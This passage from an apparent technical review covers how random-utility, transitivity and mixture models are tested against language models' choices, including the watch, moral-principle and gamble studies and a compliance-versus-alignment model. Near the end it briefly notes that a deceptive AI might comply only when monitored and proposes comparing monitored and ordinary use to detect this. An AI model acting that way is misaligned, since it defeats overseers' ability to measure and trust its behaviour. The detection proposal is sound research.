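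The proof of this converse is geometric. The observed probabilities are the coordinates of one point. Each ranking gives a point whose coordinates are all zeros and ones, and the RUMs fill the solid shape, or polytope, with these points as its corners. If the data lie outside the polytope, a flat surface separates them from it. Since the probabilities on each menu add up to one, we can make the weights that define this surface positive without changing what it separates. We can then replace the weights with nearby fractions and scale these up to whole numbers. Repeating each event as many times as its whole number gives a list that fails the test.

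A simple list of pairwise choices is tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. A ranking can satisfy at most two of these, so their probabilities can total at most 2 under a random utility model. Three probabilities of 0.7 fail this test because they total 2.1, while three of 0.6 pass with a total of 1.8, even though the more likely choices form a cycle. With up to five options and data on every pair, checking these inequalities for every set of three options is enough to determine whether a random utility model fits. For more options, mathematicians don't expect to find an efficient complete set of inequalities for pairs, because that would require P = NP, meaning that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

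### Two language models and eighteen watches

Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, made the test practical for a large experiment on language models. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4 Flash to choose from menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches, which differed in features such as size, color and price. The prompt told the model to buy one for itself ("You are the one spending the money") and to reply only with the number of its choice. The 8,807 menus consisted of every pair, every set of three, and a random 3 percent of the menus of each larger size. They presented each menu 2,000 times to each model, for about 17.6 million queries per model, and shuffled the list for each query.

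Eighteen watches have about 6.4 quadrillion possible rankings, too many to check one by one. Chang and colleagues instead used the Block–Marschak inequalities. These apply to all menus, so they filled in the probabilities for the missing menus with the values that brought a RUM closest to the data. The calculations took about two minutes per model on a consumer graphics card, including 10,000 simulated resamplings of the data. Existing methods did not finish within 24 hours.

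The test rejected every possible RUM for both models, with p-values of 0.000.

| Model | Distance to the nearest RUM | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.39 | 11.94–14.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.22 | 5.45–8.99 |

The distance is the straight-line distance between the observed probabilities and the closest point in the polytope. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between the observed and fitted probabilities of each watch on each menu. It grows with the number of menus, so 13.39 is hard to interpret by itself. Spread evenly over the 8,807 menus, it would correspond to moving about 10 percentage points of probability from one watch to another on every menu. DeepSeek's distance would correspond to about 5 points. The actual gaps may be concentrated on some menus.

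Sampling error can't explain distances this large. If a model fit a RUM exactly, random variation in 2,000 answers per menu would typically produce a distance of no more than about 2. Chang and colleagues also analyzed pilot data from a choice overload study with 25 options and 301 menus, where the distance was 2.30, or about 9 points per menu by the same calculation. The test did not reject a RUM for those data (p = 0.139). A distance must therefore be compared with the sampling error in its own experiment before it counts as evidence against a RUM.

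The rejection shows that no fixed distribution over rankings of the watches can explain either model's choices. It doesn't identify the cause, which could still be list position. Shuffling prevents a position bias from always favoring the same watch, but the bias can still affect the test.

Suppose a chooser's utilities are 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for juice, with a bonus of 1.5 for whichever drink is listed first. Offered only tea and coffee, the chooser always picks the first one listed, so tea has a probability of 1/2 when the order is random. With juice added, the chooser picks tea when tea is first and also when juice is first, because tea's utility of 2 is more than juice's bonus of 1.5. Tea's probability rises to 2/3, which violates regularity, the rule that adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen, even though the utilities and the bonus haven't changed.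 Position effects as strong as those Buchanan and Foster found with portfolios could therefore contribute to the distances for the watches. Adding each new option at the end of the list would keep the first-place bonus with the same option and rule out this explanation.

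## Stochastic transitivity

Researchers can test transitivity with pairs alone, whereas testing regularity or independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) takes menus of different sizes. Transitivity requires that someone who usually chooses tea over coffee and coffee over juice also usually chooses tea over juice. Larger language models rarely violate this requirement. But the ranking their choices follow can depend on the order of the options, since swapping the two options in every prompt often produces a different ranking.

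### Three forms of the requirement

Suppose a person chooses tea over coffee at least half the time and coffee over juice at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires them to choose tea over juice at least half the time. The moderate form requires them to do so at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates, and the strong form at least as often as the larger. With rates of 60 percent for tea over coffee and 80 percent for coffee over juice, these forms and two related conditions require the following:

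| Condition | Probability of tea over juice | Models that imply it |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | At least 0.40 | Every random utility model (RUM) |
| Weak form | At least 0.50 | Any model in which the option with the higher utility wins at least half the time |
| Moderate form | At least 0.60 | Elimination by aspects; normal noise with unequal variances |
| Strong form | At least 0.80 | Fechnerian models |
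| Product rule | 0.86 exactly | Luce's rule |

The triangle inequality can be harder to meet than weak stochastic transitivity. If both rates are 0.95, the triangle inequality requires a rate of at least 0.90 for tea over juice, while weak stochastic transitivity requires only 0.50.

When the weak form fails, the majority choices form a cycle. For example, a person might usually choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. No ranking agrees with all three majorities. It is much less serious if only the strong form fails. If the person in the table chose tea over juice 70 percent of the time, the strong form would fail, but the majority choices would still follow the ranking tea, coffee, juice.

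### What each model implies

The product rule's figure of 0.86 comes from multiplying the odds for the other two pairs, 1.5 and 4, to get odds of 6.

In a Fechnerian model, the probability of choosing x over y is F(u(x) − u(y)), where u is a fixed utility and F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee at least half the time, and coffee over juice at least half the time. Both utility gaps are then zero or more, and the gap between tea and juice is their sum, so it is at least as large as either. Because F is increasing, the probability of choosing tea over juice is at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities, which is strong stochastic transitivity.

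Every RUM that adds independent noise from one distribution to fixed utilities is Fechnerian. Tea beats coffee when its utility exceeds coffee's by more than coffee's noise exceeds tea's, and the difference between two noise terms has the same distribution for every pair. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, use this fact to prove the weak form, and it also implies the strong form. Luce's rule is the case where F is the logistic function.

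The strong form can hold even when Luce's rule fails. The careless tea drinker from earlier always has the same ranking but sometimes picks at random, and so takes the higher-ranked drink from every pair with probability 0.85. Because this probability is the same for all three pairs, the strong form holds, but the product rule would require 0.97 for tea over juice.

A general RUM implies none of the three forms. It implies only the triangle inequality, which for these drinks is

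p(tea over juice) ≥ p(tea over coffee) + p(coffee over juice) − 1

The triangle inequality is another way of writing the limit of 2 on the sum of the probabilities of choosing tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. In this form, the probability of choosing juice over tea can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of choosing coffee over tea and juice over coffee. The name comes from the rule that one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together.

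### Cycles from consistent rankings

Suppose a person's ranking each day is equally likely to be tea, coffee, juice; coffee, juice, tea; or juice, tea, coffee. The person then chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea with probability 2/3 each, because each of these preferences holds in two of the three rankings. The three probabilities add up to 2, the most that a RUM allows. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, uses this example, which comes from the Condorcet paradox in voting, to show that a RUM can violate weak stochastic transitivity.

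This person maximizes utility every day, and their choices on any given day are transitive. A cycle in majority choices is therefore compatible with maximization, though it rules out any single ranking in which the higher-ranked option in every pair is chosen at least half the time.

The rankings in this example depend on how the utilities of the three drinks vary together, but cycles can also arise when the utilities are independent. Makhijani and Ugander describe a set of dice invented by the statistician Bradley Efron. One die has a 4 on four faces and a 0 on two, another has a 3 on every face, and a third has a 6 on two faces and a 2 on four. The 4/0 die beats the 3 die with probability 2/3, the 3 die beats the 6/2 die with probability 2/3, and the 6/2 die beats the 4/0 die with probability 5/9. If each option's utility is the roll of its own die, majority choices form a cycle. Such a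 cycle can't occur when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option.

### Unequal noise

Unequal noise can also break the strong form without creating a cycle. Let the utilities be independent and normally distributed, with means of 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for juice. Tea's standard deviation is 3, because this person's taste for tea changes a lot from day to day, and the other two have standard deviations of 0.1. The probability of choosing x over y is

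Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The results are 0.63 for tea over coffee, almost 1 for coffee over juice, and 0.75 for tea over juice. The strong form fails because 0.75 is less than almost 1. The moderate form requires only 0.63, so it holds, as does the weak form.

Normal utilities like these can never produce a cycle, since the option with the higher mean always wins at least half the time. He and Natenzon prove a more general result. Choices satisfy the moderate form exactly when the probability of choosing x over y is an increasing function of

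(u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)

where d is a distance between the options. Two options that are far apart are hard to compare, so the same utility gap gives a choice closer to 50–50. In the normal example, d is the square root in the formula. In elimination by aspects, it is the total weight of the aspects that only one of the two options has.

With up to five options, pairwise choices that satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity always fit some RUM, because they also satisfy the triangle inequality. With six options, they may not fit any RUM, as He and Natenzon show with a counterexample.

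An example from the statistician L. J. Savage shows why the strong form is too strict. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out an identical bicycle with a bell, which the child would always choose over the plain one. The strong form implies that the child must also always choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony, but a bell is unlikely to affect the choice that much.

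People and animals violate the strong form in the same way. In a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo, people judged which of two rectangles was larger. They chose the slightly larger rectangle 85 percent of the time when the smaller one had a similar shape, but only 67 percent of the time when the smaller one had a different shape and the same area as before. In a 2015 study of mating calls, female túngara frogs chose call B over call A 63 percent of the time, A over C 84 percent, and B over C 69 percent. The moderate form holds in both cases. It would therefore be unremarkable for a language model to violate the strong form, and the violations might show only that some options are harder to compare than others.

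### Cycles become rarer in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in the choices of 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating Earth, and asked the models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, and in most experiments they gave each prompt ten times.

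The chance of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell sharply as models grew, to below 1 percent in the largest. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time. Cycles were also uncommon in the portfolio experiments.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a normal distribution of utility to each outcome, with its own mean and variance, using the same formula as in the tea example. These utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. The formula guarantees the weak and moderate forms but not the strong form, so a good fit is no evidence for the strong form. The accuracy score counts only which outcome wins the majority, so it provides little evidence about whether the sizes of the majorities fit.

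*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9 percent. The models also passed the study's transitivity checks.

A model's choices may follow a ranking even if its judgments of value are numerically inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between the prices of two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The researchers found inconsistencies and conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the answers. This doesn't conflict with the low rate of cycles, because the models were judging someone else's preferences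 and the inconsistency is in the strength of those preferences.

### Does "always pick A" mean indifference?

In the *Utility Engineering* experiments, models sometimes picked the same letter even when the two outcomes were swapped. GPT-4o tended to pick A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. This happened mostly on pairs with similar utilities and was rarer in larger models. For example, when choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked A in both orders. It picked the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000.

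Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have learned to express indifference by always picking A or always picking B when they have to choose. Averaging over the two orders of the options turns this pattern into a 50–50 split, and it made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

A position bias, such as a fixed bonus for the first option, would explain these results just as well. Position would then decide the close pairs and content would decide the rest, much as happened with the portfolios. Averaging over both orders improves the fit because it cancels most of the bonus. So the pattern doesn't show that the model is using the letter to express anything.

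Averaging over the two orders can also make a real preference look like indifference. If a model favors the car by 1 unit of log odds and being listed first adds 3, the car wins with probability 0.98 when it comes first and 0.12 when it comes second. The average is 0.55, compared with 0.73 without the bonus. The average still favors the car, so a constant bonus wouldn't change the ranking.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, criticize averaging more broadly because it can create transitivity where there was none. A model that always picks the first option chooses in a cycle if tea is listed before coffee, coffee before juice, and juice before tea. Reversing each pair produces the opposite cycle. Averaging the two orders gives 1/2 for every pair, which satisfies all three forms of transitivity and every other condition in the table.

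This is a good reason to test each order separately, which *Utility Engineering* doesn't do for its cycle rates. But it is unlikely to explain the trend with model size, because position bias pulls the averages toward 1/2, while the larger models chose more decisively and more often picked the same outcome in both orders.

### Gambles that tempt people into cycles

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 on gambles from experiments with people. In one set, which Tversky designed in 1969, the gambles range from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighboring gambles have similar chances of winning, so people may choose the larger prize. When they compare the two extremes, they may choose the better chance instead, which completes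 a cycle. Tversky drew the chances as sectors of a wheel, which made neighboring chances hard to tell apart. The language models received the chances as numbers, so they had less reason to choose by prize alone.

Song and colleagues collected 60,000 choices, using five sets of five gambles and six ways of writing the probabilities and prizes. They then compared two models of transitive choice, the weak form and the general RUM, with a model that allows any probabilities. Of 600 comparisons, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the RUM and one against the weak form. With five options, the triangle inequality is the only constraint a RUM puts on pairwise choices, so most of these failures were not clear cases of a cycle. For example, if A is chosen over B at a rate of 0.95, B over C at 0.95 and A over C at 0.60, the choices follow a ranking but violate the triangle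 inequality.

All 11 failures, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct, came from chat or instruct versions, which have had further training to hold conversations and follow instructions. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, had none. But the base models may have passed because they had no preference between the gambles, so this doesn't show that the extra training made choices less consistent. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders, so a base model that chose at random or always picked the first gamble would have rates near 1/2 on every pair. Such rates are in the middle of the range that a RUM allows, and the RUM was consistently the better of the two models for the base versions.

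The format of the question also affected the results. Six of the 11 failures occurred when the prompt gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, although the gambles were the same in every format.

### Rankings of moral principles

Wasson and colleagues avoided pooling in their main analysis. They gave five models pairs of one-sentence stories, each about someone violating one of seven moral principles, and asked which was morally worse. The principles were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The stories came in six blocks, from most to least severe, and each pair appeared in both orders, giving 12 sets of 21 pairs per model. The researchers switched reasoning off and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" from the model's first token.

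They tested whether each set fit a single ranking in which the higher-ranked option in every pair wins at least half the time (weak stochastic transitivity), whether it fit one in which that option wins at least 90 percent of the time, and whether it fit any mixture of rankings (a random utility model, or RUM).

| Model | Single ranking | Single ranking at 90 percent | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
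| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

These results look much worse than those of Mazeika and colleagues in large part because of the scoring. Each set of seven principles contains 35 groups of three, and a single cycle among them makes the whole set fail. The paper's list of violations contains 39 cycles in 2,100 groups, or 1.9 percent. Of the 24 sets that failed the test for a single ranking, 15 had only one cycle. The test also treats a probability of 0.501 as a majority, so some of the cycles may be near-ties.

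The mixture test is also strict. Llama 4 had one set with a single ranking at 90 percent, and that set failed. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 leave little doubt about the ranking, but they would fail because the triangle inequality requires the last to be at least 0.98.

The order of the stories was a bigger problem than cycles. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the two stories in every prompt changed the ranking or the list of violations. In one block, Grok ranked a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel as the worst offender. After the swap, she ranked second to last, behind a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

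Position bias can produce a perfect ranking. If the researcher always lists fairness before loyalty, loyalty before sanctity, and so on, a model that always picks the first story will appear to rank the principles in that order, without any cycles. Swapping the stories will reverse the ranking. Grok's two rankings for the most severe block are exact opposites except for two neighboring principles. One of them comes from Grok's only set with a ranking at 90 percent. That ranking puts a US ambassador joking about the stupidity of Americans as the worst violation and a man blocking his wife from leaving home as the mildest. A transitive and decisive set of choices can therefore have little to do with the content of the options.

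When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. Gemini was one of them, although none of its separate sets fit a mixture. The four averaged rankings were very similar, with physical care first and loyalty last. Wasson and colleagues call this agreement an artifact and report that the averaged rankings match none of the separate ones. But in their table, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as its ranking for the fourth block in both orders.

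The averages combine different stories as well as different orders, so they don't show what averaging over order alone would do. The models may also agree because they were responding to the severity of the stories instead of ranking the principles. Human raters judged the physical care violation more severe than the loyalty violation in every block.

### What reasoning changes

Both the gamble benchmark and the moral-principles study used immediate answers, so their results may not hold for models that reason first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without reasoning on tests of four axioms of rational choice: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. (This independence is a condition on gambles, not IIA.) Models that reasoned first satisfied the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. The main results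 combine the four axioms into one score, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from transitivity.

Reasoning models in that study tended to choose the gamble with the higher expected value when the prompt gave no other goal. Choosing this way is enough to make choices between gambles transitive, because expected values can be ranked. This explanation is less useful for moral violations or kayaks, which have no agreed formula for their value. In the portfolio experiment, asking smaller models to explain their reasoning first generally made position bias worse.

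Reasoning can also create cycles. If a model's reasoning leads it equally often to each of the three rankings in the Condorcet example, its final answers will form the same cycle, even though each piece of reasoning supports a consistent ranking.

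## One noisy chooser or a mixture of several

Suppose a language model chooses tea over coffee 60 percent of the time. It may rank tea first but follow that ranking unreliably. Or it may reproduce the spread of opinion in its training text, where 60 percent of writers always choose tea and the rest always choose coffee. The second case is a mixture, in which a random draw selects a chooser, who then picks the drink. Both cases give the same probabilities for tea and coffee, so distinguishing them requires evidence from other menus (sets of options) or from several answers in a row.

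### Averaging over many writers

Random utility models (RUMs) remain RUMs when we mix them. If writer i makes up a share w(i) of the population and has ranking r with probability μ(i, r), a randomly picked writer has ranking r with probability

μ(r) = Σ w(i) × μ(i, r)

These probabilities don't depend on the menu as long as the shares don't. A model that perfectly predicted a population of utility-maximizing writers would therefore pass every RUM test, even if the writers disagreed about everything.

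Luce's rule doesn't survive mixing, as the earlier example of averaging over reasoning texts showed. The same happens with two equally common writers who both follow it:

| | Tea, from tea and coffee | Tea, coffee and juice, from all three | Odds of tea to coffee, pair | Odds of tea to coffee, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First writer (weights 8, 1, 1) | 0.89 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 8 | 8 |
| Second writer (weights 1, 2, 7) | 0.33 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
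| Mixture | 0.61 | 0.45, 0.15, 0.40 | 1.57 | 3 |

When juice is also available, it attracts most of the second writer's choices. The first writer then makes three quarters of the choices of tea or coffee, instead of half, so the odds between tea and coffee move toward that writer's 8 to 1. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) therefore fails in the mixture, although it holds for each writer.

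A mixture of just two Luce choosers can also produce a cycle in pairwise choices. If 60 percent of writers have weights of 9 for tea, 3 for juice and 1 for coffee, and the other 40 percent almost always follow the ranking coffee, juice, tea, the mixture picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea with probabilities of about 0.54, 0.55 and 0.55.

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, cites a result by Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train that mixtures of Luce rules can approximate any RUM. Calling a language model a mixture of Luce choosers therefore adds almost nothing to saying that it fits a RUM, unless we limit the number of choosers.

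A model that predicted people's choices perfectly could also fail the RUM test, because people don't always maximize utility. A model that predicted shoppers well, for example, would reproduce their attraction effects. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, gave 20 models gambles that tend to produce preference cycles in people. Of the 330 cycles they found, 222 ran in the direction typical of people.

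The shares may also change with the menu, because the list of options is evidence about who is choosing. Suppose adding juice to the list raises the first writer's share from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of tea then rises from 0.61 to 0.73, which violates regularity even though both writers follow Luce's rule. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper that models a population of users as a mixture of Luce choosers, allows the mix to differ between prompts in this way. But if the shares can change freely with the menu, a mixture of rankings can fit any choice probabilities.

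### Several answers in a row

A mixture and a noisy chooser make different predictions about consecutive choices. Suppose someone in the two-writer example has just taken juice from the menu of three. There is now a 7/8 chance that this person is the second writer, so a good predictor should lower the probability of tea over coffee from 0.61 to 0.40. If the person had taken tea instead, the predictor should raise that probability to 0.83. With a single noisy chooser whose utilities and noise we already know, earlier choices would not change the prediction.

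In a similar test, Song and colleagues gave each of 12 models a record of its ten most recent choices between gambles and checked 30 sets of choices per model. On average, the number of sets consistent with a mixture of rankings fell from 26.4 to 16.7, and the number consistent with a single ranking fell from 22.7 to 11.1. If the record had settled each model on one writer, the number consistent with a single ranking should have risen. The test is imperfect, however, because each pair of gambles came with a different history, and a mixture whose shares change from one pair to the next can fail both checks.

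Training may also narrow a mixture. In the same study, base models fit a mixture of rankings in 28.5 of 30 sets on average, compared with 24.9 for chat and instruct models. But base models fit a single ranking in only 19.9 sets, compared with 24.4 for the others. We would expect this if base models imitate many writers and later training favors one of them. But probabilities close to 1/2 also fit a mixture of rankings. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, which only pulls the probabilities toward 1/2, increased the average number of sets that fit a mixture from 25.2 to 28.1.

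### Seven models on four tasks

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young looked for mixtures in seven open-weight models. They used four sets of 50 items and asked which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a set many times, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, some of which gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian.

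To test strong stochastic transitivity, they sorted the items by how often each won. Then, for each group of three, they measured how far the first item's win rate against the third fell short of what the strong form requires, and averaged these shortfalls. Sampling error alone produces some shortfall, so they simulated 1,000 data sets in which an item's chance of winning depended only on the gap between the two items' overall win rates. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real shortfall was larger than sampling error could explain.

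The excess shortfall remained statistically significant when the test was repeated separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order, to rule out effects of either. Its size varied greatly, with a median of 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car and 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. An excess as small as 0.0002 could come from the simulation method, which only approximates a chooser with fixed utilities.

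Testing one order at a time doesn't remove position bias. Suppose a model's utilities are 0.5 for coffee, 0 for tea and −0.5 for juice, being listed first adds 1, and the prompts always list tea before coffee and either one before juice. Softmax then gives 0.62 for tea over coffee, 0.88 for coffee over juice, and 0.82 for tea over juice. Strong stochastic transitivity requires tea over juice to be at least 0.88, the larger of the other two probabilities, so it fails even though the utilities never change.

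Pooling the two orders fixes this, because the average is again an increasing function of the utility gap. The pooled data also failed the test, but they combine four wordings, and a model might rank jokes differently when it plays a comedian. Averaging the two orders within each wording would avoid both problems.

The letters used to label the items could also cause violations, even without any preference between the items. The algorithm in the paper picks two random letters for each pair of items and keeps them for every repetition. Within one order, a bias toward one of the letters would then favor the same item every time, and other pairs would have different letters.

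### What the violations rule out

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, however noisy it is. Their argument relies on the statement that all RUMs satisfy the strong form, which holds only when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The test rejects a Fechnerian model, but a single ordering can still violate the strong form if some options have more noise than others.

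The paper's alternative, a mixture of orderings, is itself a random utility model because each component is one, so the comparison is between one Fechnerian chooser and several. The paper also groups the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted with models that have the same noise for every outcome, but their model gives each outcome its own variance.

The two explanations are hard to separate, as one of the paper's examples shows. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about city populations fit a mixture in which Denver, the 19th largest US city, ranks 41st in the largest component and third in components with a combined weight of 41 percent. A single ranking with much more uncertainty about Denver than about other cities would also violate the strong form.

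A clear cycle would be better evidence against a single ranking, and Chawla and colleagues give one. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favors sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. This is only one of 19,600 groups of three in that set, and the paper doesn't report how often such cycles occur beyond what sampling error would produce.

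### How many components?

The mixture model in the paper has up to five components, each with its own utilities. Component k has weight π(k). It tosses a coin with probability α(k) and otherwise follows Luce's rule, so the probability of choosing x over y is

p(x over y) = Σ π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × v(k, x) / (v(k, x) + v(k, y))]

where v(k, x) is the weight that component k gives to x. The coin tosses allow for models that say they are picking at random because they don't want to choose.

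The researchers counted small components less than large ones. Two equal components count as 2, while two with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as 1.4.

| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
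| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

\* The fitting procedure did not converge well.

The mixture predicted held-out pairs as well as or better than a single Luce chooser in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car. This is good evidence against a single Luce chooser. But the paper did not compare the mixture with the obvious alternative, a single ranking with unequal noise.

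The components also explain the violations poorly. In eight of the 28 combinations, the fitted mixture had only one component. A single component satisfies the strong form by construction, but the choices violated it in all eight. One of the eight, OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, had one of the largest violations in the study. Across all 28 combinations, the number of components correlates only weakly, at about 0.3, with the size of the violations in the separate tests.

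Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that pairwise choices can reveal the components of a mixture of two Luce choosers if there are at least five items, apart from exceptional cases. Five items give ten pairwise probabilities, enough to determine the nine unknowns: four relative weights for each chooser and the first chooser's share. Four items give only six probabilities for seven unknowns. The theorem assumes exact probabilities and doesn't cover coin tosses or more than two choosers. In simulations, Chawla and colleagues recovered up to four components well but had more trouble with five, so the two counts of 4.9 are less reliable.

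The components can look like different systems of values. In the runaway car dilemma, data from human volunteers gave a main component with 59 percent of the weight, which tends to spare children and pregnant women, and a second with 26 percent, which tends to spare people of high status. Gemma 4 31B's only component resembles the first, while Gemma 3 12B's components resemble neither. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

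But the count for the human volunteers was 2.6, lower than for four of the seven models. If the components came from disagreements among human writers, we might expect a crowd to have at least as many as one model, although the human data were sparser. The factual tasks are a stronger reason for caution, because OLMo 3 7B had 4.9 components on city populations, where differences in values can't be the cause. Chawla and colleagues attribute these components to confusion about particular items, which could also explain some of the components in the moral task.

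A mixture can also come from one person whose ranking changes. In a commentary on Kalenscher and colleagues' *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) treat a changing ranking and weak stochastic transitivity as two ways to model variability in one person's choices. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the changing-ranking model to individual patients.

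### Larger menus

Comparisons between pairs can't test regularity, so a mixture may predict them well and still fail when options are added. Chang and colleagues rejected every RUM for the choices two other language models made among watches. This rules out any mixture of rankings with fixed shares, however many components it has, and therefore any such mixture of Luce rules. We don't know whether the seven models in the mixture study would pass the same test.

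The model could still be imitating many writers despite the rejection, if their shares change with the menu or if the writers themselves don't always maximize utility. Position bias could also explain the rejection. To support a mixture on larger menus, researchers would need to predict how the shares change before looking at the choices.

### Separating a person's preferences from the AI's own

In Suleymanov's Luce Alignment Model, there are just two choosers, and each has a clear role. An AI chooses on behalf of a person, the principal. With probability α it follows the principal's Luce weights u, and otherwise it follows its own weights v:

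p(x, S) = α × u(x) / Σ u(y) + (1 − α) × v(x) / Σ v(y)

Suleymanov calls α the AI's compliance and the similarity of u and v its alignment. An AI with the same preferences as its principal makes the principal's choices at any level of compliance. So does a fully compliant AI, but if its own preferences are very different, a small drop in compliance could do a lot of harm.

In this model, the AI's choices violate IIA if and only if it is partly compliant and its weights are not proportional to the principal's. This makes the violations useful. If an analyst can also observe the principal's choices, two options x and y on two menus S and T are enough to calculate α. Write p for the AI's probabilities and h for the principal's, and let

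Δ = p(x, S) p(y, T) − p(y, S) p(x, T)

Φ = p(x, S) h(y, T) + h(x, S) p(y, T) − p(x, T) h(y, S) − h(x, T) p(y, S)

Δ is zero when the AI's odds between x and y are the same on both menus. Φ is the same comparison between the AI and the principal, in both directions. Each set of weights satisfies IIA separately, so Δ equals α(1 − α) times a term that depends only on u and v, and Φ equals (1 − α) times the same term. Therefore, Δ/Φ = α.

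We can try this on the two writers, treating the first as the principal and the second as the AI's own preferences. For tea and coffee on the menus of three and two, Δ is 0.083 and Φ is 0.167, so α is 0.5. Subtracting half of the principal's probabilities from the AI's and doubling the result gives 0.1 for tea, 0.2 for coffee and 0.7 for juice, which match the AI's own preferences on the menu of three.

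If the AI and the principal always choose alike, the analyst can't distinguish full compliance from full alignment. If their choices differ but the AI's choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the AI's compliance must be zero.

When only the AI's choices are available, there are four or more options, and the choices violate IIA, the choices still determine both sets of weights, apart from exceptional cases. They don't determine which set is the AI's and which is its principal's. An AI that follows its principal three quarters of the time chooses with the same probabilities as one that follows its own preferences three quarters of the time and has the two sets of weights swapped. The analyst can therefore measure how far apart the two sets are without knowing which is which. Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in monitored experiments with compliance in ordinary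 use, since a deceptive AI might comply only when someone is watching.

Suleymanov's paper is purely theoretical, and applying it to language models would be difficult. The estimates need a lot of data. With 100 answers per menu from the AI, the standard error of Δ in the example is about 0.045, more than half of Δ. The Luce Alignment Model also assumes that every violation of IIA comes from a second set of preferences. In the commercial classifier Jev, irrelevant labels changed the odds even though nobody's tastes were involved. An analyst who assumed the model was correct would interpret those changes as misalignment.

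The analyst can check for this mistake by computing α from every pair of options and every pair of menus with a usable violation. If the model is right, the values must all be the same, but an effect of list length or position would normally make them differ. The model is also a mixture of two Luce rules and therefore a RUM, so choices like those among the watches would rule it out, whatever weights the analyst assigned to the principal and the AI.

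## Boltzmann rationality in inverse reinforcement learning

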